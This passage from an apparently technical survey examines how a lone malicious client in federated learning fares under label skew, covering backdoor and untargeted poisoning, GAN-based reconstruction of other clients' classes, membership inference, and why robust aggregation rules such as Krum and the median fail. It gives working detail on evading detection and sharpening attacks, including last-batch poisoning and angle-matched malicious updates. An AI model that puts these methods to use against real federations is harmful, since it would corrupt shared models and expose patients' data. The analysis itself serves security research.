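An insider that uses its own shard unchanged is in much the same position as a misled attacker, because its data also don't match the overall mix. In the illustrative alpha 0.9 split, every client's distance from the overall mix is about 0.5 or more, and at that distance attack success in the table had at least halved. If the result holds for one insider, even mild skew would make a trigger backdoor less effective for most insiders.

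The insider could reduce the distance by discarding data, but that would not supply the classes it lacks. Client 4 in the alpha 0.1 split holds 8,800 images from three classes. To balance them, it would have to cut each class to 450 images, the size of its smallest class. That would leave 1,350 images and reduce its distance only from 3.7 to 2.3.

### Poison in the last batch

Zawad and colleagues also found that the timing of the poison within a client's own training matters. On FEMNIST, they compared four schedules with the same total amount of poison. They poisoned either 10% of each of ten batches or 20% of each of the first five, middle five or last five. Poisoning the last five gave the highest attack success.

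Poisoning only the last batch worked about as well as poisoning the last five and used a fifth as much poisoned data. In one version, the poisoned examples made up 0.2% of all the training data, about a tenth of the amount in earlier studies. Attacking early or late in the federation's training made little difference.

This is probably because each training step starts where the previous one ended. Clean batches partly undo a poisoned batch that comes before them, but no batch follows the last one before the client sends its update. The calculation of when a false label outweighs a true one leaves out this effect because it assumes a single training step, so there is no batch order.

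The timing of the poison mattered more when the data were more skewed. As the skew index rose, the attack's success fell when the attackers spread the poison evenly across batches, but held up much better when they put it in the last batch. Of the paper's findings, this is the most likely to apply to a lone insider, because the effect arises inside one client's training. The server would still scale down the insider's update by its weight, which is much less of a problem for attackers who control half the clients in a round.

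Last-batch poisoning also requires more access than ordinary data poisoning. Training software usually shuffles a client's examples, which would spread the poisoned ones across all the batches. To control the order, the insider would need to tamper with the training code as well as the data.

### What the server can do about it

In one defence that Zawad and colleagues tried, the server keeps a small dataset with an even class mix and trains each client's model on it before averaging. When this dataset was a tenth the size of all the training data, attack success fell from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST and from 100% to 36% on the tweets. Few servers in a real federation would have that much representative data. The server also needs to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents by revealing only the combined update.

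Another defence makes a client wait a minimum number of rounds before the server may pick it again, so that the backdoor has time to fade. The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 83% with a wait of 10 rounds, 23% with 20 and 11% with 50. On FEMNIST it fell similarly, from 87% to 16% and then 14%.

These waits do not fit the published set-up. If the server picks 20 of 200 clients per round, it has used every client after ten rounds, and a wait of 20 rounds would need at least 400 clients. For FEMNIST, the same wait would need 340 clients, but the set-up has 179. Zawad and colleagues do not say whether they used more clients or ran some rounds with fewer, and the sharp drop comes exactly where the server would run out of clients. The defence may work, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

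They also tried to spot malicious clients by comparing the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous shared model. At high skew, honest clients' last layers differed from the shared one at least as much as malicious clients' did, so the comparison could no longer separate the two groups.

### A backdoor that gains from skew

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. Their attack, CollaPois, has two steps.

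1. The attacker pools data from all its compromised clients and trains one backdoored model, X, on them.
2. Whenever the server picks a compromised client, the client sends the difference between X and the current shared model, multiplied by a random number between 0.9 and 1.

The malicious updates all pull the model towards the same point in every round. Honest updates point in different directions, so they partly cancel out. Heavy skew in the client data makes them cancel more, so they counteract the backdoor less, while the malicious updates stay as strong as before.

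The experiments used 5,600 clients for tweets and 3,400 for FEMNIST, and the server picked 1% of them per round. With 1% of clients compromised, average attack success was 83.3% at alpha 0.01 (very uneven data), 80.0% at alpha 1 and 79.9% at alpha 100, so extreme skew helped the attack slightly. Under MetaFed, a training method that gives each client a personal model based partly on similar clients' models, success instead rose slightly as the data became more even.

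Lai and colleagues also explain why ordinary data poisoning does not gain from skew. Each malicious client trains on its own skewed data, so the malicious updates scatter as much as the honest ones. This agrees with Zawad and colleagues, but Lai and colleagues' own attack differs, particularly in its use of pooled data.

Pooling also brings the attacker's class mix closer to the overall one. If clients draw their class mixes independently and hold equal amounts of data, pooling the data of m clients divides the expected chi-squared distance by m. For ten equal classes, with α applied to each class, one client's expected distance is 9/(10α + 1). At α = 0.1 this is 4.5 for one client and 0.45 for ten pooled clients. A lone insider has nobody to pool with, so although it could still send the same pull towards X in every round it joins, X would carry the bias of its own shard.

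Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share of malicious clients for the shared model to move towards X in one round, in the worst case where the honest clients' combined update points the opposite way. It depends on the angles between honest updates and the combined malicious update, which they assume to follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\frac{|C|}{|N|} \ge \frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}$$

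C is the set of malicious clients, N is the set of all clients, and a and b are the limits of the random multiplier, here 0.9 and 1. If every honest update lies at 1 radian (57 degrees), the bound is 34%. At 1.3 radians (74 degrees), which would mean greater skew, it is 14%. One hospital among five (20%) would exceed the 14% bound but not the 34% bound.

The bound does not explain why the attacks succeeded in the experiments, because the attackers controlled at most 1% of the clients, well below the bound. It also concerns only whether the shared model moves in the right direction, which is a weaker result than a working backdoor.

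The success rates also need some caution because Lai and colleagues count every test input that the model assigns to the target class, including inputs that already belong there. If positive and negative tweets are about equally common, a perfect model with no backdoor would have a success rate of about 50%. Zawad and colleagues leave such inputs out.

The backdoor worked better on some clients than on others. Lai and colleagues ranked honest clients by how well the model did on their ordinary inputs plus how often the trigger worked on them. On FEMNIST, the trigger worked on 98% of inputs from the top 1% of clients, whose class mixes were most like the attacker's, and on 32% of inputs from the bottom half, whose class mixes were least similar. Some gap was bound to appear because the ranking includes attack success, but the link with class mix suggests that a backdoor trained on one insider's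 data would work best against clients with similar class mixes.

### Untargeted attacks under skew

Three further studies test untargeted attacks. In *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), the malicious clients do not communicate. Each trains honestly, then reverses part or all of the resulting change, choosing the size of the reversal based on how far the shared model has moved in recent rounds. A lone insider could use this method unchanged, but the experiments on skewed data used the default of 20 malicious clients out of 100.

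The skew parameter p is the probability that an example of a given class goes to the group of clients assigned to that class. The Purchase dataset of shopping records has 100 classes and is split among 100 clients, so each group is a single client. At p = 0.9 each client holds about 90% of one class, and even at p = 0.1 it holds ten times the 1% it would hold under an even split. On MNIST, which has ten classes, p = 0.1 gives even data.

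Mouri and colleagues say in their main text that the attack does less damage on Purchase as skew grows, because the unattacked model is already less accurate. In their appendix, which covers MNIST and two other combining rules on Purchase, they say that the damage stays roughly the same at every level of skew.

The first result may come from measuring damage as the number of accuracy points lost. Suppose an attack reduces any model to 1% accuracy, which is chance level for 100 classes. A model that started at 74% loses 73 points, while one that skew alone had already lowered to 60% loses 59. The measured damage is 14 points smaller, although the final model is just as useless.

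The defence matters more in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Under local differential privacy, clients add random noise during or after training so that their updates reveal little about any one example. The tests of skew used MNIST and 20 clients, two or three of them malicious. The malicious clients trained the model to make more errors, then used updates intercepted from honest clients to adjust the result so that it would get past the server's rule.

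Under Multi-Krum, two malicious clients stopped the model from learning at alpha 1, 10 and 100 in two of the three privacy schemes, while the third scheme required three malicious clients. Multi-Krum strongly resisted the attack when the data were closer to even. Under trimmed mean, accuracy was higher at alpha 1 than at alpha 100. The researchers suggest that a malicious client with lopsided data produces extreme parameter values, which trimmed mean discards.

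Neither result is much evidence about severe skew. In the most uneven setting, alpha 1, each class is spread about as widely as if ten of the 20 clients held equal shares of it. At alpha 100, a client's share of a class is typically within about 10% of an even share, so the data are nearly even. Two attackers still stopped training at this setting, which is surprising, and skew is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

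*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has no data and controls fake clients making up as much as half of the federation. One version of the attack generates images that the shared model cannot classify confidently. The other generates images that do not belong to a chosen class and labels them as that class. In both, the attacker trains on the fabricated images and keeps the update close enough to the shared model to avoid detection.

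The researchers varied skew with a Dirichlet distribution and report that both versions of the attack cut accuracy by about half in most settings, even with defences. Because the attacker has no data, skew can affect this attack only through the honest clients and the server's aggregation rule. That makes it a useful comparison for attacks that use the insider's own data.

### Why the results disagree

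| Study | Attack | Malicious clients | Reported effect of more skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zawad and colleagues | Trigger backdoor, separate shards | Half of each round | Success falls and varies more |
| Lai and colleagues | Trigger backdoor, pooled data | 1% of all clients | Success rises slightly |
| Mouri and colleagues | Untargeted, no cooperation | 20% of all clients | Damage falls on Purchase, or stays about the same |
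| Wang, Tong and colleagues | Untargeted, with added privacy noise | 2 or 3 of 20 | More damage under Multi-Krum, not necessarily under trimmed mean |
| Huang and colleagues | Untargeted, no real data | Up to half | Accuracy about halved in most settings |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's aim. A trigger backdoor works only if one specific behaviour survives averaging and carries over to unfamiliar inputs, so training it on a narrow shard of data can weaken it. An untargeted attack only has to make the model worse, which almost any damaging update direction can do.

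The server's aggregation rule can also reverse the effect of uneven data. Skew makes honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious update is harder to distinguish from them. But it also makes the insider's update more extreme and therefore easier to remove. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the rule compares whole updates or individual parameters.

None of these results comes from varying skew with a single malicious client. The smallest malicious groups were two of 20 clients, in the tests under local differential privacy, and four of 3,400, in CollaPois's FEMNIST runs with 0.1% of clients compromised.

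### Two uses for one shard

The chi-squared distance describes the class mix of the insider's shard, while class share compares how much of a class the insider holds with what everyone else holds. A small distance helps with planting a trigger because the insider can train it on many kinds of input. To make the model misread a whole class, the insider needs a large enough share of that class for its false labels to outweigh the honest clients' true ones. The table shows both measures for four clients from the illustrative splits.

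| Client | Chi-squared distance | Largest class share | Weight needed to flip that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 4, alpha 0.1 | 3.7 | 99% of class 6 | 0.01 |
| Client 9, alpha 0.1 | 1.9 | 8% of class 9 | 11.5 |
| Client 1, alpha 0.9 | 0.6 | 41% of class 3 | 1.4 |
| Client 9, alpha 0.9 | 1.5 | 36% of class 7 | 1.8 |

Client 4 is poorly suited to planting a general trigger but could flip class 6 very easily. Client 9 at alpha 0.1 is poorly suited to both attacks because its shard is small and lopsided. Client 1 at alpha 0.9 is fairly well suited to both because its shard is large and its class mix is close to the overall one.

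An insider could also choose a backdoor to suit its data. Client 4, which has nearly all the examples of class 6, might plant a trigger that works only on images of that class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green-car backdoor, which one client planted in one round, is similar because it had to work only on cars. Client 4's backdoor would count as a failure in a test that applies the trigger to every class, even though it did what the attacker wanted.

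## What the insider can learn about classes it does not hold

An insider can count its own examples, but to choose among the attacks above it also needs to know what the other clients hold. Its only evidence is the shared model, which changes each round by the clients' combined updates. An insider that took part in a round can subtract its own contribution from that change, as in Bhagoji and colleagues' attack, to get the honest clients' total. In a federation of two, that total is the other client's update.

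Label skew makes the aggregate more revealing because a few clients hold most of a class's examples. In the illustrative alpha 0.1 split, client 4 holds 99% of class 6, so the model learns that class almost entirely from client 4's data. At alpha 0.9, the largest owner holds 33%, and the model learns from examples held by all ten clients. The insider cannot identify the owner from the model alone, but in a small federation it may know which hospital specialises in what.

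### Drawing a class from the shared model

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed that one participant can produce likenesses of a class it has never seen. Their attack uses the shared model as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. For example, if the victim holds classes a and b and the insider holds classes b and c, the insider can target class a.

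1. Everyone trains normally until the shared model reaches a set accuracy.
2. The insider copies the latest model and trains a generator to make images that the copy classifies as a.
3. It labels those images c, trains on them together with its own data, and uploads the result.
4. The victim trains next. The model now confuses its real examples of a with class c, so the victim's training sharpens the features that set a apart.
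5. The insider downloads the sharper model and returns to step 2.

An insider could skip step 3 and only watch the model improve. When Hitaj and colleagues compared the two versions on handwritten digits, the one with fake labels produced much clearer images. The generator began to work well once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy.

In Hitaj and colleagues' most relevant experiment, 40 honest participants each held photographs of a different person, and the one insider held no data. The insider still produced a recognisable likeness of a victim's face. The paper shows the results as pictures, without a similarity score. The participants trained in turn and uploaded their changes to a central server, so an insider would probably have less influence when FedAvg scales down its update.

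### A likeness or a record

The generator produces a typical member of the class, not a copy of a training record. The narrower the class, the more this reveals. If every picture in a class shows Alice, a typical member looks like Alice, perhaps with her glasses and brown hair. When Hitaj and colleagues targeted the horse class of CIFAR-10, which has about 6,000 pictures, they got generic horses. If the class label were a meaningless code, an insider could learn from such images that the class contains horses, but nothing about a particular horse.

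What the insider learns from medical data depends on the class. Generic records may reveal nothing of interest, but a class made up of cancer patients would yield synthetic patients who all have cancer, which shows what kind of records the victim holds.

Label skew alone does not expose individuals. A hospital might hold every pneumonia scan in a federation, but if the scans come from thousands of patients, a generated scan mostly shows what pneumonia looks like. In the 41-participant experiment, by contrast, each class belonged to one participant and depicted one person. Hitaj and colleagues call federated learning "fundamentally broken", which is too sweeping for federations whose classes each cover many people.

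Hitaj and colleagues also tested differential privacy that protects single records. The attack still worked with privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter (a smaller budget means more noise). At 0.01 the attack failed, but so did the shared model. This kind of privacy hides individual records but not what all of a client's records have in common. They suggested protecting each client's whole dataset, but did not know how to build a practical system for this. Secure aggregation does not help either, because the insider needs only the shared model.

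### Rejecting the insider's updates

The server can try to discard the updates that carry the fake images. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, propose a rule called InferGuard. The server calculates the median update m, as the median rule does, and keeps client k's update only if

$$\|\Delta_k - m\| \le \lambda \|m\|$$

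The server then averages the updates it kept. If m is (3, 4), with length 5, and λ is 2, the server accepts any update within a distance of 10 from m. It would keep (9, 12), which is exactly 10 away, and reject (10, 14), which is about 12.2 away.

Xu and colleagues simulated ten clients, one of them malicious, and divided each class among five clients. The insider tried to reconstruct images of a class it did not hold. The table gives the structural similarity between the insider's images and real ones, where 1 means identical and a lower score means a better defence. The third column gives the lowest score among the ten methods they compared with InferGuard, including plain averaging.

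| Data | Plain averaging | Best compared method | InferGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Clothing | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Faces | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| House numbers | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

InferGuard was the best defense on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, house numbers, compressing the updates worked better. Multi-Krum raised the attack's score to 0.66 on the handwritten digits because the server accepted the insider's update in almost every round. In a more skewed test, where each client held three classes, the attack scored 0.50 against plain averaging and 0.27 against InferGuard.

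InferGuard's advantage over plain averaging nearly disappeared when the insider adapted. Xu and colleagues had the insider keep each parameter close to its value in the shared model, within 0.0016 on the digits. InferGuard then scored 0.48, against 0.50 for plain averaging. They also tuned λ separately for each dataset, between 1.2 and 3.0, but an operator would have to choose it without seeing the attack's results.

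No rule of this kind can stop the insider from reading the shared model, so the insider can still run the passive version of the attack. Since five clients held each class, even a sharp reconstruction would blend their data.

### Testing whether a record is in the training data

In membership inference, the insider already has a record, such as a particular person's brain scan, and tries to find out whether another client trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive, for instance if the other client's data come from a study of depression. The method works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones.

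In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021) tested whether one participant can tell which scans another trained on, using models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. They divided 8,356 training scans among eight participants and let each participant attack each of the other seven, for 56 pairs in total. The attacker used the shared models from the last five rounds to train a classifier to tell its own training scans from unseen ones. It then applied the classifier to a mixture of the victim's training scans and unseen scans. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they counted any higher accuracy as a success.

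| Participants' data | Successful attacks, of 56 | Average accuracy when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts, same age mix | 56 | 60.1% |
| Equal amounts, different age mixes | 28 | 61.0% |
| Different amounts and age mixes | 25 | 64.1% |

The last column leaves out every failed attack, which makes skew appear to help the attacker. Averaged over all 56 pairs, accuracy in the most uneven setting was about 49%, no better than guessing, but it varied widely between pairs. Participant 4 identified participant 8's scans with 83% accuracy, while participant 6 reached 27% against the same victim. Attacks worked best between participants with similar age mixes.

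Some of the 83% may come from age instead of memorisation. An attacker whose own scans mostly come from people in their seventies can learn to guess that older people are members. That rule would do well against a victim with similar patients and badly against one with young patients, even if the model had memorised nothing. It would also explain accuracies far below 50%. An attacker that knew the victim's age mix could exploit these by reversing its answers. Gupta and colleagues could have tested this by matching the unseen scans to each victim's patients by age.

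### Poisoning to sharpen the test

The insider can also disturb the model to test whether other clients hold particular records. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the insider assign false labels to the records it wants to test, then send an update that makes the shared model worse on them. If an honest client holds one of those records with its true label, that client's training repairs the damage. The insider therefore treats a record as a member of the training data if the model still classifies it correctly. As in label flipping, true and false labels compete to influence the model, but here they compete over individual records.

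To avoid standing out, the insider mixes in an update from correctly labelled records:

$$g_{\text{malicious}} = \alpha\, g_{\text{attack}} + g_{\text{mask}}$$

Here α is a scaling factor, not the Dirichlet parameter. The insider chooses α and the masking records so that the angle between its update and any honest update is at most the largest angle between two honest updates. Uneven client data increase the angles between honest updates, so the insider's update can deviate further.

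In the main experiments, one of ten clients was malicious, eight took part in each round, and the insider tested 300 records. In the uneven version, each example had a 50% chance of going to the group of clients tied to its class. Mo and colleagues also propose a defence, angular trimmed mean, which drops the updates with the largest average angle to the others. The table gives the percentage of records that the insider classified correctly.

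| Data | Passive attack, uneven data | Poisoning, even data | Poisoning, uneven data | Poisoning, uneven data, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 62% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 91% | 79% | 65% |
| STL10 photographs | 59% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Facial expressions | 58% | 93% | 95% | 81% |

The first three columns of results use plain averaging. Mo and colleagues conclude that even data make the attack easier, but this holds only for the two photograph datasets, not the other two. On the hospital records, the insider identified every true member but also wrongly flagged some non-members. This would be expected if training on similar records at other clients repaired the model on records that no client held.

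The percentages come from the best round of each run, and a real insider would not know which round that was. With 300 records and 800 rounds, an insider that made new random guesses every round would score about 59% in its best round. The passive attack is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, though the poisoning results are well above 59%.

The main experiments also let the insider see the honest updates. In a test without that access, ten of 50 clients were malicious and reached 86% on uneven hospital records under plain averaging. A lone insider has no accomplices, but it doesn't need to disguise its update against plain averaging. Dilution is a more serious obstacle. With one malicious client, accuracy fell overall as Mo and colleagues increased the federation from eight clients to 30.

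### Estimating the overall class mix

A trigger backdoor benefits from data that resemble the federation's overall class mix, which the insider can try to estimate from two successive shared models. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, start from the observation that training on a mixture of classes moves the model by roughly the weighted sum of the moves that each class would cause. Write Δw for the observed change in the shared model, D_c for the change that training on class c alone would produce, and p_c for that class's share of the data. The insider calculates each D_c itself and looks for the shares that best reproduce the observed change:

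$$\hat p = \arg\min_p \Big\| \Delta w - \sum_c p_c D_c \Big\|, \qquad \sum_c p_c = 1$$

Suppose a model has two parameters. Training on cats alone would move them by (4, 0), and training on dogs alone would move them by (0, 2). If the shared model moved by (1, 1.5), the data were 25% cats and 75% dogs. For a real model, Liu and colleagues search for the best-fitting mix with an evolutionary algorithm, which takes about four seconds.

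Liu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 100 clients, ten per round, at alpha 1 and 0.1. They estimated the class mix in each of the first 30 rounds and measured each estimate's distance from the true mix. In every setting, the estimate was much closer to the truth than a typical client's own mix, and it was as accurate early in training as later. Noise from differential privacy made the estimates less accurate, but they were still closer to the truth than a client's own mix. They report these errors only in charts.

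The estimates fluctuated more at alpha 0.1 because the insider sees the class mix of only ten of the 100 clients in a round. At that alpha, the mix of ten clients has an expected chi-squared distance of 0.45 from the overall mix, by the same calculation as for pooled attackers. So even an insider who estimated one round's mix perfectly would be about as far off as the misled attackers whose success halved in Zawad and colleagues' test. Averaging ten rounds, as Liu and colleagues suggest, would reduce the distance to about 0.05.

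A lone insider may struggle to collect enough rounds, because it needs the shared model from two consecutive rounds for each estimate. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, the insider is picked twice in a row about five times in 500 rounds. A hospital that trains in every round gets a new estimate each time.

Two other conditions in the experiment favoured the attacker. Each client made only one training step per round, and the weighted sum is most accurate in that case. The attacker also held 1% of MNIST, about 600 images, to fill gaps in its data. An insider with three classes cannot calculate D_c for the other seven without outside examples. Liu and colleagues mention that stronger attackers could reconstruct examples from the model, but they did not test this.

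An insider that also knows the size of the federation's dataset can use the estimate to calculate its share of the class, and from that the weight its false labels need. In the earlier example, an insider with 500 of a class's 5,000 images needed a weight above 9. If it wrongly estimated that the class had 4,000 images, it would calculate a threshold of 7, and an attack with a weight of 8 would fail.

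## How robust aggregation fails when honest clients differ

To defend against a malicious client, a server can replace FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of updates that differ from the rest. Under label skew, honest clients that hold different classes also send updates that differ from one another. The most unusual update may come from an honest client with data that no other client has.

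### Three rules and one rare disease

Let n be the number of clients in a round and q the number of malicious clients the server assumes. Most comparisons include three aggregation rules.

- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps a single update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − q − 2 nearest others, and it picks the update with the smallest total. The proof behind it needs n to be larger than 2q + 2, so a server that assumes one malicious client needs at least five clients.
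- The coordinate-wise median, or middle value, does not require the server to choose q, but honest clients must be in the majority.
- The trimmed mean drops m values at each end before averaging. As Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) explain in *KeTS*, m must be at least the number of malicious clients and less than half of n.

Suppose five honest hospitals of equal size train a model with two parameters. Hospitals A to D see the same common diseases. Only hospital E has scans of a rare disease, and parameter 2 controls how readily the model recognises it.

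| Hospital | Change to parameter 1 | Change to parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1 |
| D | 5 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 10 |

The server assumes one malicious client, so Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. B is at a squared distance of 1 from both A and D, so its score is 2. The scores are 3 for A and D, 7 for C and 233 for E, so Krum picks B's update. With m = 1, the trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values of each parameter. For parameter 1 it drops 0 and 6 and averages 4, 5 and 5. For parameter 2 it drops −1 and 10 and averages 0, 0 and 1.

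| Rule | Change to parameter 1 | Change to parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4 | 2 |
| Krum | 5 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.67 | 0.33 |

Even the 0.33 comes from hospital C. Hospital E could send 1 or 1,000 for parameter 2 without changing the result of any of the three rules. Hospital E holds the same scans in every round, so the rules discard its contribution each time, and the model never learns to recognize the disease.

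If hospital E were an insider that mislabelled its rare scans, the same rules would stop the attack, but the model would still have no correct examples of the disease, just as if E had withheld them.

### Two federations that look the same to the server

No aggregation rule that uses only the updates can both keep an honest hospital E and reject a malicious one. In a second federation, E could be an insider that has no rare scans but has put false labels on ordinary ones and sends the same update, (0, 10), as the honest E. The server would receive the same five updates in both federations, so any rule would give the same output.

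If E is honest, the server should average all five updates, which gives (4, 2). If E is malicious, it should average only the other four, which gives (5, 0). These points are 2.24 apart, so any single output is at least 1.12 away from one of them. The best compromise is the midpoint, (4.5, 1), which is off by 1.12 in both cases.

The two right answers are D/n apart, where D is the distance from the unusual update to the average of the others and n is the number of clients. The unavoidable error is therefore at least D/(2n). This bound grows as the unusual client's data become more unusual and shrinks as more clients take part. Here D is 11.2 and n is 5, so the bound is 1.12. With the same D and 100 clients, it would be 0.056.

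Watching several rounds does not help if the insider keeps up the imitation, but outside information does. A server with its own correctly labelled scans of the rare disease could test the model with and without E's update, and an auditor could look at E's records. In a federation, the server will often have neither the scans nor access to an auditor.

### An error that more training does not remove

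Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) turn this argument into a theorem in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They assume that each honest client's loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least μ. A fraction δ of the clients is malicious. The honest clients' gradients (the directions in which their losses rise fastest) differ from the average honest gradient by at most ζ² in mean square. For any training algorithm, they construct a federation of this kind in which the final error satisfies

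$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x}) - f^\star] \ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where f is the average loss of the honest clients, x̂ is the model that the algorithm produces, and f* is the lowest loss any model could reach. Ω means "at least some constant times". The bound contains no number of rounds, so longer training does not get past it. It disappears only if nobody is malicious or the honest clients all agree. For the same ζ², one insider among five clients has a floor 20 times as high as one among 100. The constant is unspecified, so the theorem does not translate into points of accuracy.

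Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way round the floor. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the best model, and a malicious update stands out more and more as training goes on. Their proof then requires the spread of honest gradients to be at most B² times the squared length of the average one, with

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

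where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. If c were 1, one insider among ten would require B² to be below 1/6. The guarantee would then cover only mild differences between clients, even though the training may work well beyond it.

### Copying an honest client

A single insider can decide the result under these rules by sending an update identical to an honest client's. Suppose 100 honest clients train a single parameter, and half of them send +1 and half −1, so the right answer is 0. The insider copies one of the clients that sent +1, and the server now has 51 updates of +1 and 50 of −1. The plain average is about 0.01, but the median is +1, and Krum also picks +1.

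In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, the malicious clients choose one honest client and repeat its update in every round, so the server gives that client's data too much weight. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. The insider must see the update it copies, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic, but an insider with data similar to the chosen client's could send a similar update without seeing the original.

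The researchers tested this on MNIST digits, which they sorted by class and divided among the honest clients in order. They also measured how much the rules reduce performance when nobody attacks, using 20 clients and making each class smaller than the one before it. In the mimic test, five of 25 clients were malicious and the classes were balanced. The results also include two other rules. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, such as the previous round's result, moves any update that is too far from the guess closer to it, and then averages all the updates.

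| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Karimireddy and colleagues say that, with no attacker, models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three largest classes. A model that recognized only three of ten equally common digits would score about 30%, so the test set must have had the same imbalance as the training data. On a balanced test set, the accuracy losses would be far larger. When the clients' data were even, accuracy stayed above 90% under the mimic attack with every rule.

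The mimic attack in this test came from 20% of the clients, the same share as one hospital in a federation of five. Among 25 clients, though, five copies do more harm than one, and the researchers did not test a single copy. How much one copy matters depends on how evenly the honest clients divide. One copy decided the result above because the honest clients split exactly in half.

### Bucketing and mixing

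The bucketing columns show the proposed remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups called buckets, and applies the robust rule to the averages. With buckets of s clients, the squared differences between honest averages shrink by a factor of s. But the share of malicious inputs can grow by the same factor, because one insider contaminates its whole bucket. When s is 2, one insider among ten clients becomes one contaminated bucket out of five.

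This helps when several clients hold each kind of data, but does little for the only client that holds a class. In the hospital example, there are 15 ways to group the five hospitals into buckets of two. If the server takes the median of the buckets, the change to parameter 2 is between 0 and 1 in every grouping and averages 0.4, because the bucket that contains hospital E is still an outlier. Under plain averaging, the change is 2.

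*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over the random shuffles. Malicious clients can do the most damage in an unlucky round, when bucketing may not reduce the differences at all. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − q updates closest to it, including itself. In the paper's experiments, this consistently gave an output closer to the true average than bucketing did.

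Mixing does not help the lone holder either. In the hospital example, it replaces each of the updates from A to D with the average of those four, (5, 0), and E's update with (3.75, 2.75). Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all output (5, 0), so hospital E loses even the small influence it had under some of the bucketings.

Mimicry also remains a problem for these remedies. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) tests a version in which the malicious clients copy an unusual honest client whose update has many other honest updates around it. This was often the most damaging of the five attacks tested, even with bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing.

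Centred clipping lost little accuracy in either test. It still counts every client, so a client that is the only holder of some kind of data, and pushes in the same direction every round, gradually moves the model that way. In the hospital example, suppose the server's guess is (5, 0) and it shortens any deviation longer than 2 to a length of 2. Hospital E then changes parameter 2 by 0.36 in each round, compared with 2 under plain averaging. An insider in E's place would have the same steady influence, as it would under a cap on update length. Karimireddy and colleagues cite a proof for centred clipping that covers up to 10% malicious clients, which includes one hospital in ten but not one in five.

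### How many malicious clients uneven data allow

Before 2023, the theoretical limit for any robust rule was that malicious clients had to be fewer than half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove a lower limit for uneven data in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They write L_i for the loss of honest client i, L_H for the average loss of the honest clients, and H for the set of honest clients, and they assume that

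$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \ \le\ G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2$$

for every model θ. The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. G² is the part of it that can remain even when the average gradient is zero, and B² measures how fast the spread may grow as the average gradient gets longer. If f of n clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all federations of this kind unless

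$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below this limit, called the breakdown point, the error can still be as large as

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

The theorem assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, that G is greater than zero, and that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

The threshold 1/(2 + B²) also follows from a bound on the aggregation rule's error. A robust rule has a coefficient κ if the squared error of its output is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. Under the assumption above, that squared error is at most κG² plus κB² times the squared length of the average gradient. Once κB² reaches 1, the error may be as large as the gradient, and a step need not improve the model. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). With this κ, the condition κB² < 1 becomes fB² < n − 2f, which is the same as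 f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With one insider, f is 1 and the condition becomes B² < n − 2. The guarantee therefore fails once B² reaches 8 with ten clients, including the insider, or 3 with five. The error bound rises steeply as B² approaches this limit. The table gives the bound for one insider among ten clients, as a multiple of G²/8μ.

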